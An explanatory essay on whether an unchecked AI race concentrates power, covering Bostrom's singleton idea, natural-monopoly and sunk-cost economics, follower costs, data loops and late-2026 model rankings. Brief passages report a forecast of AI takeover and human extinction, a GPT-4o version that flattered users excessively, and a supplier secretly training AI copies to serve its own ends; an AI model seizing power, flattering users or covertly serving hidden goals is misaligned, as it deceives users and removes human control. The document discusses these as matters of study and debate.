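# Does unchecked competition in AI end in concentrated power?

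## What is the argument, and whom does it answer?

In the debate over who should control artificial intelligence, supporters of the concentration argument argue that an unchecked race to build the most capable AI will itself leave power in one or very few hands, so refusing to coordinate does not keep power spread out. They direct this argument at pluralists, who think power over AI is safest when many independent developers, states and users share it, and who suspect that warnings about a destructive AI race mostly serve to justify central control.

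*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of human-level AI might go badly, lists some disputed measures that increase control: reserving frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability reached so far) for governments or trusted parties, restricting information about AI research, and restricting open-source models. Other measures push towards distribution, such as spreading AI widely and making its development more transparent. According to the essay, a measure against one disaster may make another more likely. For instance, keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists also keeps it away from people who might have used it to check its owner's power.

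The economist Robin Hanson sets out the pluralist expectation in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He was responding to a petition by ten thousand people for a six-month moratorium, and to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide shutdown, both of which he opposed. Hanson argues that most innovation has come in small steps, and that even in fast periods such as the industrial revolution, a single breakthrough has rarely changed everything at once. He expects the same of AI, with many organisations supplying many systems while law and competition push each supplier to behave. "The best AIs in each area have many similarly able competitors," he writes. In such a world, nobody gets far enough ahead to dictate terms. Other things being equal, though, Hanson expects the owners of AI, and of the hardware, energy, patents and land it needs, to grow richer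 relative to everyone else.

### The reply, step by step

Someone who makes the concentration argument denies that those similarly able competitors will last. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Returns favour the largest or the first developer. More money, computing hardware and users yield better AI, and better AI attracts more of each.
2. The leader's advantage grows, or at least lasts. It does not leak away through publication, hiring, copying or theft.
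3. The leader can turn a lasting advantage into power over others, whether economic, political or military.
4. Rivals cannot restore the balance by catching up, by banding together, or by using law or force.
5. Power will therefore concentrate in any case, and the real choice lies between coordination that answers to the public and concentration that answers to nobody.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. A reader who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% is only an illustration, but it shows how four plausible premises can fall well short of justifying the "will" in step 5. A supporter can answer that a one-in-four chance of rule by whoever wins a race is reason enough to act.

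If all four premises are true, power concentrates unless somebody intervenes. The choice in step 5 follows only if we also assume that no other remedy would work and that the coordinating body would answer to the public.

### Where the argument comes from

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005). *What is a Singleton?* defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The definition covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human), and even a moral code that spreads to everyone and enforces itself. A singleton could also contain a great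 variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. *What is an AI singleton?*, a study page for an AI safety textbook, defines the term more narrowly as an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans. A federation of states is a singleton in Bostrom's sense but not in the textbook's, and step 5 concerns Bostrom's broader sense.

Bostrom's note already contains a short version of the reply to pluralists. One reason he gives for wanting a singleton is to avoid extreme inequality, which could arise if a state, an elite or an individual gained a decisive technological advantage and used it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. The winner might then become a singleton anyway, whereas one "created ex ante [beforehand] could have led to a more equitable distribution of benefits". The final choice can therefore be between a singleton created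 by agreement and one created by whoever wins the competition.

Bostrom also saw a drawback to a singleton. When a state goes bad, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, and better ideas and technology may spread from abroad. None of this can happen to a singleton, because it has no neighbours. He still judged it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one, though he allowed that the question was open. He pointed to the long historical movement from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies.

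Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a mechanism. According to Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages for complete world domination, and whether it would use that advantage to form a singleton. The answer depends largely on the gap between the leading project and the next one. Faster progress widens the gap, while the spread of ideas or a government that confiscates the winnings can shrink it. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, leaders were a few months to a few years ahead. How much of a lead is enough also depends on the circumstances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate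 the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Grace's post also included a dissent by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. He argued that new technologies usually diffuse. A small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it will normally sell or lease its technology, because a technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he found conceivable but unlikely. Even that jump would turn a billion dollars' worth of work into only ten trillion dollars' worth, which he acknowledged in the comments was a modest fraction of world output. However, the required jump depends heavily on the starting budget, and a project that begins with a hundred billion dollars would need only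 about a 100-fold jump.

In the same year, the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* brought a different fear of competition into the debate. Moloch is Alexander's name for competition that forces everyone to give up what they value. One of his examples is an island of rats who make art until their numbers outgrow the food supply. A sect that abandons art and scavenges full time loses fewer members each generation than the others, and eventually no rat makes art, although none of them set out to abolish it. Alexander's remedy is a single "gardener" over the whole system, a superintelligence with human values and a lead large enough to suppress all competition. *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch*, a reply, argues that this is too pessimistic. It says that Alexander assumes everyone is wholly selfish, and that reducing selfishness from 100% to 95% would do most of what is needed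 for niceness to survive.

The Moloch worry and the concentration argument both count against an unchecked race. The Moloch worry is that competition continues and makes everyone worse off, while the concentration argument is that it stops because somebody has won. A critic of racing can fear both outcomes but cannot expect both at once. The Moloch worry is in some ways harder for pluralists to answer, because keeping rivals level also keeps them competing. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* makes the related point that some forms of openness about code and research could make the race closer.

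### Four outcomes that go by one name

"Concentrated power" can refer to at least four outcomes, which do not all need the same steps. Writers on both sides speak of them as though they were one.

| Outcome | What it would look like | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A few dominant firms | Several developers share the frontier and newcomers cannot join them | Step 1, up to a point: size shuts out small developers but does not favour the largest firm over the second-largest |
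| One dominant firm | A single developer supplies most advanced AI | Steps 1 and 2, within the market |
| One dominant state | One government can overrule all the others | Steps 2, 3 and 4, between countries |
| A singleton | One highest decision-making body for the whole world | Steps 1 to 4 at full strength if a race winner forms it; none of them if it forms by agreement |

The least demanding outcome is a few dominant firms. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes something like this when it warns that power may concentrate among those who control AI supply chains, such as model developers and chip suppliers. Evidence that only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models supports that prediction, but it gives little support to the prediction of a singleton. If those companies stay level with one another for years, that counts against a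 singleton, because step 2 has then failed.

A firm can also dominate a market without ruling anyone. Grace describes an AI so capable that all its running copies together achieve far more than the rest of humanity. The company that made it sells versions to a range of organisations, adapted to each buyer's goals. In a sense that company's AI has taken over the world, but the copies act on behalf of much of society and do not form a single strategic unit. The company would have enormous market power, meaning it could keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow, but it could not command its customers. The example depends on buyers really controlling the copies they pay for. A supplier that could switch the copies off at will, or had secretly trained them to serve its own ends, would be much more powerful.

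Today's firms are far from dominating the world even economically. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. It also warns that a group that seizes one institution, even a powerful government, may still be a long way from controlling all the important decisions about the future.

State dominance can arise without a monopoly at home. A country might have five competing AI developers that together put it far ahead of every other country. One outcome can also turn into another. In a scenario invented by 80,000 Hours, the United States government merges all American AI development under a nine-seat council and gives the leading company three seats. The country pulls ahead of the rest of the world, and company executives quietly come to steer the council. The scenario illustrates how a firm could gain global influence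 by working through a state, but it is deliberately simplified and isn't evidence of how likely that is.

The opposite of concentrated power is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent actors hold advanced AI and none can dominate the rest. A world with a few dominant AI firms may still be multipolar if no firm can overrule the others or governments. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, uses the term differently. It counts superintelligences rather than their owners, so a world in which a single company runs twenty of them could count as multipolar.

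### Who holds the reply, and who holds only parts of it

Many people conclude that AI will end in a singleton without going through the steps of the argument. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts futures in which one AI controls everything with futures in which many AIs have roughly equal power, and notes that most discussion of AI, at least until recently, has assumed the former. Some writers derive the singleton from "foom", which is very rapid, runaway self-improvement by one system. Others take it for granted.

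The complete reply, with its conclusion about accountable coordination, is harder to find in a single source. Bostrom came close in 2005, but he offered it as one consideration among several and said only that a singleton made in advance "could" share benefits more fairly. 80,000 Hours treats the premises as serious possibilities. The first developer to automate AI research might pull away from its competitors and entrench its lead, and a small group with a huge AI workforce might then seize institutions that once needed thousands of willing people to run. But the same profile also gives reasons why power might stay distributed by default. The feedback from automated research could be weak, and voters, media and governments will resist losing power. 80,000 Hours also does not accept that a benevolent dictatorship is the only way to escape the other dangers of AI. It thinks some combination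 of domestic regulation, international coordination and technical work could be enough.

Several pluralists accept parts of the argument. *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts step 1 almost without reservation. It argues that more intelligence takes more computing power, data and electricity, so AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres, whereas the computers of the 1970s were getting smaller and more widely distributed. The essay favours a decentralised future and treats this trend as bad news for it. *The Polarity Problem* argues that several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one, because people would be less likely to lose all power, but it concedes that a fast first mover would make a single winner more likely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues only that decentralised futures deserve more attention, both as possibilities and as goals. Such writers treat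 Hanson's forecast as a goal, so they could be wrong about what an unchecked race would produce and still reject central control.

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an Oxford economist, accepts much of the danger but draws a different conclusion. He expects AI to produce far more inequality than anything experienced so far unless countermeasures are taken. His main remedy is competition policy, together with changes to political institutions. Governments would intervene to keep the market open, but this would fall well short of the central control that pluralists fear.

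Others accept that there is a race towards dominance but doubt that any human would end up dominant. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview for 80,000 Hours, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes superintelligences directing robots to build more industry, and says that whoever gets such an economy first will gain unheard-of economic and military advantages. But by default he expects AI takeover and human extinction, because the AI systems could pursue their goals better without people. He puts the odds of a better outcome at roughly 25–30%. If he is right about the default, step 5 misdescribes the danger, since the developer that won the race would lose control along with everyone else.

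## Do costs and data leave room for only one developer?

Step 1 of the concentration argument is that returns favour the largest or the first developer. There are two main reasons to believe this, and evidence against one isn't evidence against the other. First, a frontier model costs a lot to train but little to run, so one developer might serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Second, a developer with more users may collect more data, which improves its model and attracts still more users.

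### The test for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the market is a natural monopoly when

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of splitting Q between two firms.

Suppose that training a model costs F and answering each query costs c. One developer then spends F + cQ to answer Q queries. Two developers must each train a model, so together they spend 2F + cQ, however they divide the queries. One developer is therefore cheaper by F at every level of demand, so AI passes the test on these assumptions.

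How much this matters depends on how large F is compared with other costs. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a legal scholar, give rough figures for OpenAI of perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to run models for its users. The table shows the results of the test for those figures, and then as demand grows.

| Case | One developer | Two developers | Extra cost of the second |
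|---|---|---|---|
| Training $1bn, running $5bn | $6bn | $7bn | 17% |
| Ten times the usage, same training cost | $51bn | $52bn | 2% |
| Ten times the usage, ten times the training cost | $60bn | $70bn | 17% |

The market in the middle row is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, but that would matter little in practice, because a second developer could recover the 2% by offering something slightly different or slightly better.

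A market can also fail the test if running costs per unit rise as a firm grows. In Goldstein and Salib's example, once a ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, a newcomer may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the owner can. Suppose rising running costs add a term dQ² to the cost of producing Q. Two firms that split the output equally then save dQ²/2 in running costs but pay an extra fixed cost F, so a single firm is cheaper only while Q is below √(2F/d).

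The factory is an imperfect comparison, though, because a developer that fills one data centre can rent another and copy its model onto the new machines without training it again. Costs would rise with size only if something else got harder, such as managing a huge firm. It is safer to assume that AI passes the strict test and to ask whether the saving is big enough to keep rivals out.

### When rivals keep raising the stakes

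The bottom row of the table is the worrying one for pluralists, because demand and the cost of training have both grown tenfold, leaving a second developer as expensive relative to demand as before. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, explains why this can happen. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. When the sunk cost is fixed, as with a factory of a standard size, a larger market has room for more firms. But when firms compete by spending ever more on quality, a larger market also makes outspending rivals more rewarding, so spending rises with the market and the number of firms need not.

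A textbook version of Sutton's model makes the point with a little algebra. Suppose N equal firms serve customers who spend S in total, and each firm earns S/N² before paying its sunk cost F. If F is fixed, firms enter until S/N² = F, which gives N = √(S/F). A market a hundred times larger then holds ten times as many firms. Now let each firm choose its quality, and suppose that 1% more quality raises the sunk cost by β%. Once every firm has chosen its best level of spending and no further firm can enter at a profit, the number of firms satisfies

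(N − 1)²/N = β/2.

S cancels out, so the number of firms does not depend on how much customers spend. The market holds four firms if β is 4.5 and ten if β is 16.2.

Sutton's result weakens the case that a booming AI market will have room for many frontier developers, but it gives no reason to expect only one. The number depends on how steeply costs rise with quality. Few firms survive the spending when money easily buys a better product, but more can stay when even a huge budget buys only a modest improvement, because outspending rivals is then a poor strategy.

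### The case for concentration

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania applied the idea of natural monopoly to machine learning in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), before ChatGPT existed. As Goldstein and Salib quote the argument, the computation for training is a high fixed cost and each query adds little to it, so the average cost per query should keep falling as usage grows. Narechania also conceded that software's fixed costs were modest compared with those of a power plant and a grid, so duplicating them wasted less. That concession is weaker now that a single training run may cost a billion dollars.

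*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) extends the argument from models to the technology they depend on. It divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. New applications appear all the time, but a few firms dominate chip production, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud.

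This matters for pluralists because competition in one layer can depend on a monopoly in another. Narechania and Sitaraman consider open-source development an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition. A company that downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can avoid depending on the model's developer, but it still needs chips and somewhere to run them. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave these other layers out of their analysis, but they agree that chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated than models. They are unsure whether that will last, since Google already makes its own AI chips and other firms are trying to challenge Nvidia.

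The economist Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra reached a more mixed conclusion in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of the working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, begins by describing fierce competition. By October 2024, 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92%. Some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs.

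Low prices can lead to monopoly. If several firms sell the same thing and compete only on price, the price falls to the cost of running the model. Nobody then recovers the cost of training, and firms drop out until the survivors can charge more. Korinek and Vipra see several forces that could decide which firms survive. Computing power for frontier models had grown 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, good training data was becoming scarce, and few people could build the best systems. One model also serves many industries, from copyediting to medicine, so its developer can spread the cost more widely than a specialised rival can. Users may also stay with a system because they already know how to use it.

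None of these forces is enough on its own to leave only one developer. Scarce talent and expensive chips shut out a start-up with ten employees, but they don't obviously prevent Google from competing with OpenAI. Korinek and Vipra warn of "monopoly or oligopoly". The evidence on inputs supports oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, much better than monopoly.

### The case against a single winner

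Goldstein and Salib's reply starts from the size of the market. They compare OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion with running costs of $5 billion and a training run that costs perhaps $1 billion. On these numbers, more than $8 billion is left after running costs to cover the $1 billion fixed cost of training. That cost would be a weak barrier to entry, since investors would be happy to pay it.

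A training run is only part of the fixed cost. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose a lot of money, which they attribute to heavy investment in research, development and growth. If their figures are right and OpenAI is losing money, it must be spending more than $8 billion on things other than running its models, at least eight times the cost of the training run. Some of that pays for expansion that a cautious rival could skip, but failed experiments, researchers' salaries and preparatory runs are harder to avoid. This looks like Sutton's escalating spending, and it makes competing at the frontier much more expensive than the $1 billion training run alone.

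They argue next that capability rises slowly with computing power. Performance follows a power law, so by their account doubling it takes several orders of magnitude more computation, which makes β large in Sutton's terms. If doubling quality takes a hundred times the spending, β is about 6.6 and the formula gives five firms. If it takes a thousand times the spending, β is about 10 and the formula gives between six and seven. These figures assume that a model's measured performance is the quality customers pay for. If a small technical improvement makes a model far more useful, β is lower and there is room for fewer firms.

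*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct way to estimate how far a smaller budget sets a developer back. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Capability rose in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, with an average slope of 0.168. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computation and equally good methods would therefore score 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units lower, which is about eight months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The slope is uncertain because Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, but using the individual families still gives a lag of between six and ten months.

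A developer with a tenth of a larger rival's training computation would be eight months behind if it knew what the rival knows. This is a strong argument against the idea that the biggest budget wins, though an eight-month lead may matter a great deal to a customer or an army.

Goldstein and Salib add that the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling because developers find more efficient ways to train. They cite an estimate that this cost halves every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, they argue, the first railway company would have kept its monopoly for a few years at most before a competitor laid a second line for a fraction of the price.

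The last step in the argument concerns fast followers, developers that match the leader's capability some months later at much lower cost. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a considerably better model, for just over $5 million. Analysts at SemiAnalysis objected that this figure left out the cost of the research needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, and that now that DeepSeek has done the research, anyone can repeat the training for about $5 million.

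### What a follower pays

Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given capability is falling differ by more than they seem to. If it halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a factor of about six. They separated the capability that came from extra computation from the capability that came from better methods. Among frontier models, better methods added 0.297 units of capability a year, and a developer would otherwise have needed about six times the computation to gain as much (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

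If a leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a follower that matches the model later would pay roughly the following, counting only efficiency gains.

| Follower's delay | Cost if it halves every eight months | Cost if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $595 million | $408 million |
| 12 months | $354 million | $167 million |
| 24 months | $125 million | $28 million |
| 36 months | $44 million | $5 million |

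Goldstein and Salib write that training a model as good as today's best is cheap six months later. Efficiency gains alone do not make it cheap, because a follower would still pay 40–60% of the leader's bill after six months. The discount becomes very large only after two or three years. DeepSeek's saving fits this pattern, since V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4 and cost about a twentieth as much to train. Halving the cost every eight months would produce a sixfold fall over that time, and cutting it sixfold each year would produce about a 23-fold fall. One comparison can't settle which rate is right, especially as chips also improved and V3 was better than GPT-4.

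The leader also keeps advancing. Suppose frontier computation keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, as Korinek and Vipra found, and a follower tries to stay exactly one year behind. Each year it must match a model that used 4.1 times as much computation as the one before. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, the follower's own computing needs grow by about 45% a year, though they never exceed about 9% of the computation the leader is using at the time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the follower's needs shrink by about a third each year for as long as the trend lasts.

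We can't tell from the data which of these worlds we live in. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. They also assume that better methods help equally at every scale, because they lacked the data to check. That assumption may be wrong. According to Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, many improvements bring little or no benefit in small training runs and much larger benefits in big ones (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026). In his made-up example, a method saves 10% at a small scale and makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. If most progress is like that, a follower on a small budget gets less out of a borrowed method than the leader did.

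### Followers need something to follow

The figures above describe what a follower would pay if it had the methods. Ho and colleagues measured the efficiency of frontier models, which mostly come from the leading developers, so their sixfold gain shows what the leaders learned to do, not whether anyone else learned it. They also excluded models trained by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This keeps copying from inflating their estimate, but leaves open how much real followers rely on copying.

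A follower that depends on distillation or published research can stay close behind a leader and still be unable to compete if the leader cuts off access. The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies' choices. Goldstein and Salib list Meta among the firms whose free models keep pace with the frontier. But *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) reports that Meta introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without downloadable weights. Other suppliers remain, and developers had by then published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Even so, how open the market for near-frontier models remains depends on the next few release decisions.

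Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $140 million, which dozens of companies and most governments could afford.

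The word "most" allows for exceptions, and in the discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more without contradicting the statement. Even so, raw training computation now looks like a weaker barrier than the billion-dollar forecasts implied.

Having $140 million may not be enough to reach the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said the company believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If that's right, part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge, which competitors can't rent as they can computing power. He also called computation an important foundation for AI research, which includes the experiments that come before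 the final training run. The disclosure therefore weakens the claim that money keeps rivals out and makes the argument depend more on step 2, that the leader's know-how stays with the leader.

### Will customers pay for second best?

A follower also needs buyers. Goldstein and Salib argue that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its model can do and no open-weight model can. Those tasks keep changing as followers catch up, but they may still bring in most of the revenue. A company with a difficult engineering problem may pay a great deal for a model that solves it and nothing for one that falls just short, while followers compete for low-profit routine work.

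*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) simulates a market of four equal firms, each starting with a quarter of the market, and assumes that a model's value depends on how it compares with its competitors. When one firm permanently raises its research effort by 50% and the others don't respond, it captures nearly the whole market within five years. This result requires the other three firms to lose almost all their business without spending more to save it, which is hard to believe of companies such as Google. Customers who care mainly about quality will also leave a leader quickly if it falls behind. When the leading firm in the simulation stops innovating, its share falls from 25% to almost nothing within three years.

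Customers also disagree about what "best" means. Ho and colleagues' single scale predicted most scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Goldstein and Salib expect some customers to pay for several models because of differences like these. Such differences protect firms from a price war that would otherwise keep them all from recovering the cost of training.

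History gives the same side some support. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and had the money and computers to exploit it. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, though partly with money from large technology companies, including Microsoft. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that a newcomer can beat an incumbent than that it can do so without another incumbent's backing.

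Goldstein and Salib would not be troubled if a handful of firms shared high profits at the frontier, because they think temporary profits reward innovation and followers will soon compete them away. They argue against one firm dominating, but their argument largely does not rule out the milder outcome of a few dominant firms. On costs alone, a few dominant firms are more likely than one.

### The data feedback loop

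Data could still tip the market towards one firm even if training were cheap. In a data feedback loop, more users generate more data, which improves the model, which attracts more users. Narechania emphasizes the advantage of being first, because the first application in a market gathers recent, relevant data from real customers before any competitor can. Korinek and Vipra think that network effects, in which each user directly makes a service more valuable to the others, are weaker for AI models than for social media, but they list the data loop among the other forces that could still concentrate the market.

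Whether the loop produces a monopoly depends on how efficiently a firm turns usage into training data and how quickly that data goes out of date as customers start asking for different things. Zhang and Zhang divided the first by the second and simulated the market at ratios from 0.5 to 2.5, giving one firm a 10% head start in data. Below about 1.5, the head start faded and the market settled into four roughly equal firms. Above that, the head start grew until one firm had the whole market.

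The idea of a threshold helps explain how a modest change in technology could turn a stable market into a monopoly, but the specific value of 1.5 is much less useful. Zhang and Zhang set the ratio at 1.2 in their baseline, just under the threshold, without measuring it in any real firm, so the simulated industry starts out stable by assumption.

Their formula for when a market tips also conflicts with their simulation. The formula multiplies three things: the data a firm gains divided by the data it loses, customers' sensitivity to quality, and the contribution of data to capability. The market tips if the product exceeds a stabilising force, which they set at 0.6. But in the steady state they analyse, a firm gains exactly as much data as it loses, so the first term is always 1. With their other settings, the product is 1 × 1.875 × 0.845, or about 1.6, so the market should tip at every ratio,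 including those at which the simulation stays competitive. The formula and the simulation can't both be right about the threshold, and neither shows which side of it the real industry is on.

### Learning that keeps customers

Xu and colleagues study a different loop, one that makes customers stay without making the model any better. Their setup has three companies: a developer, a company that adapts the developer's model into a product, as the coding tool Cursor does, and a rival developer that arrives later. As the company in the middle works with one model, it learns that model's quirks and builds its own tests and instructions around them. Staying with that model then becomes cheaper, while switching to another means redoing much of this work.

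The first developer also decides how open to be, which covers everything from documentation to downloadable weights. Openness makes its model easier to adapt and so encourages use. It also teaches customers things that they can reuse with a competitor's model. With equal prices and openness once the rival arrives, the customer stays if

kQ1 ≥ η1,

where Q1 is how much it used the first model, k is how much it learned from each unit of use, and η1 is how open the developer was. The left side is the experience that ties the customer to the first model, and the right side is the knowledge that makes leaving easier.

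The developer's best strategy changes as k rises. When customers learn little, it opens up fully, charges a high fee and lets them go when the rival appears. When they learn somewhat more, keeping them becomes worthwhile, so it restricts openness. With stronger learning still, it cuts its fee to encourage heavy early use, and because customers gain experience from that use, it can become more open again without losing them. In one of Xu and colleagues' worked cases, openness can range from 0 to 0.55. A developer that charges the high fee keeps its customers only if openness is at or below about 0.32, and the lower fee raises this limit to about 0.38.

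A developer may therefore open its model because it expects to lose customers or because it has already made leaving expensive, so openness does not always mean that customers can easily leave. Xu and colleagues find that requiring openness sometimes backfires, because the developer stops trying to keep the customer and raises its price.

But this loop helps each developer keep the customers it already has, and different developers have different customers. It can preserve a market with three or four large firms just as easily as it can protect a single firm. The loop also weakens when experience carries over from one model to another. In an extension that allows for this, Xu and colleagues find that the first developer has more difficulty keeping customers.

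### Does user data still matter?

Goldstein and Salib think the data loop belongs to an earlier period of AI. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more human writing, so whoever had the most text had an advantage. Reinforcement learning has since become the main method. A developer gives a model hard problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the correct ones. Engineers have to invent the problems and build the virtual environments where the model works on them. Chat logs from hundreds of millions of users contribute little to this work.

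Goldstein and Salib add that too much training on users' preferences can make a model less useful. They see a sign of this in a version of GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, a problem OpenAI had to deal with. If the returns to more user data diminish and eventually turn negative, the feedback loop between user data and model quality will not keep widening a developer's lead.

Zhang and Zhang draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same shift. They expect training on human feedback and synthetic data to push the industry over their threshold, because these methods turn usage into training material more efficiently than training on public text did. They disagree with Goldstein and Salib about where the feedback comes from. The number of customers matters a great deal if a model learns from customers' corrections, but hardly at all if it learns from problems that engineers wrote.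 Goldstein and Salib have the better argument for mathematics and much of programming, where computers can check the answers.

However, somebody has to design thousands of built environments, and a developer pays for them once, no matter how many customers it has. Reinforcement learning therefore weakens the data loop but adds to the fixed costs on which the natural-monopoly argument rests. A large developer can spread those costs over more sales, although a rival can hire engineers more easily than it can acquire another firm's users.

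### Data from working agents

AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks rather than just answering questions, could bring the loop back. When an agent fixes a fault in a company's software, the tests pass or fail, and an engineer accepts or rejects the change. The developer gets a difficult problem, a record of the attempt and a verdict on the result. Engineers build artificial environments to get the same things, but here a paying customer supplies them. Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on a much clearer line between "user data" and "environments" than agents would leave.

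They consider a similar possibility. An AI learning an electrician's trade might watch the work by video and tell a person what to do, because no virtual environment captures the work well enough. They doubt that this would count as user data in the usual sense, since the developer might well be paying the electrician. They also question whether the volume of such data would be scarce, rather than well-designed rewards. They do not rule the possibility out, but think the present evidence for it is weak.

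Having many agents at work would give a developer a lasting advantage only if its customers let it train on their work, which a bank or a law firm may well refuse. The developer would also need access to the records, which the company that built the product may keep for itself. Xu and colleagues give the example of code assistants, whose makers can use the suggestions that programmers accept or reject to improve their own product. What the maker learns this way ties it to a model, but the model's developer learns nothing.

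The extra data must also remain valuable at very large volumes. Suppose each doubling of data improves a model by the same amount, as each doubling of computation roughly does. A competitor with half as many agents at work is then one doubling behind, whether the leader has a million completed tasks or a billion. This is a real disadvantage, but the competitor can make up for it with better methods or by paying people to produce examples.

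The loop should be strongest where built environments are poorest, which is in work whose results take months to appear, depend on private information or need a human judge. Managing a factory or treating a chronic illness might qualify. A developer with thousands of hospitals as customers could learn things about treatment that no competitor could buy or simulate. But it would learn little from those hospitals about running a factory, and another firm could lead there. Unless skill in one field carries over strongly to others, data from agents is more likely to produce different leaders in different fields than one leader in all of them.

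## How concentrated is AI development in 2026?

In November 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had the most capable published models, and they were overtaking one another within weeks. That fits a market with room for a few developers better than a winner-take-all market. Chip supply is more concentrated than model supply, and one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

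### Who is in first place?

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single Intelligence Index. When it launched the index's fifth version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI made the top five models, and Google's best model scored 50.

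A day later Google took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 points according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Less than three weeks later Anthropic retook first place with Claude Fable 5.2, which has 65 points in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. By 17 November OpenAI had moved into second place with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which came third.

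| Best score on the fifth version | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| 17 November | 65 | 62 | 60 |
| 18 November | 65 | 62 | 61 |

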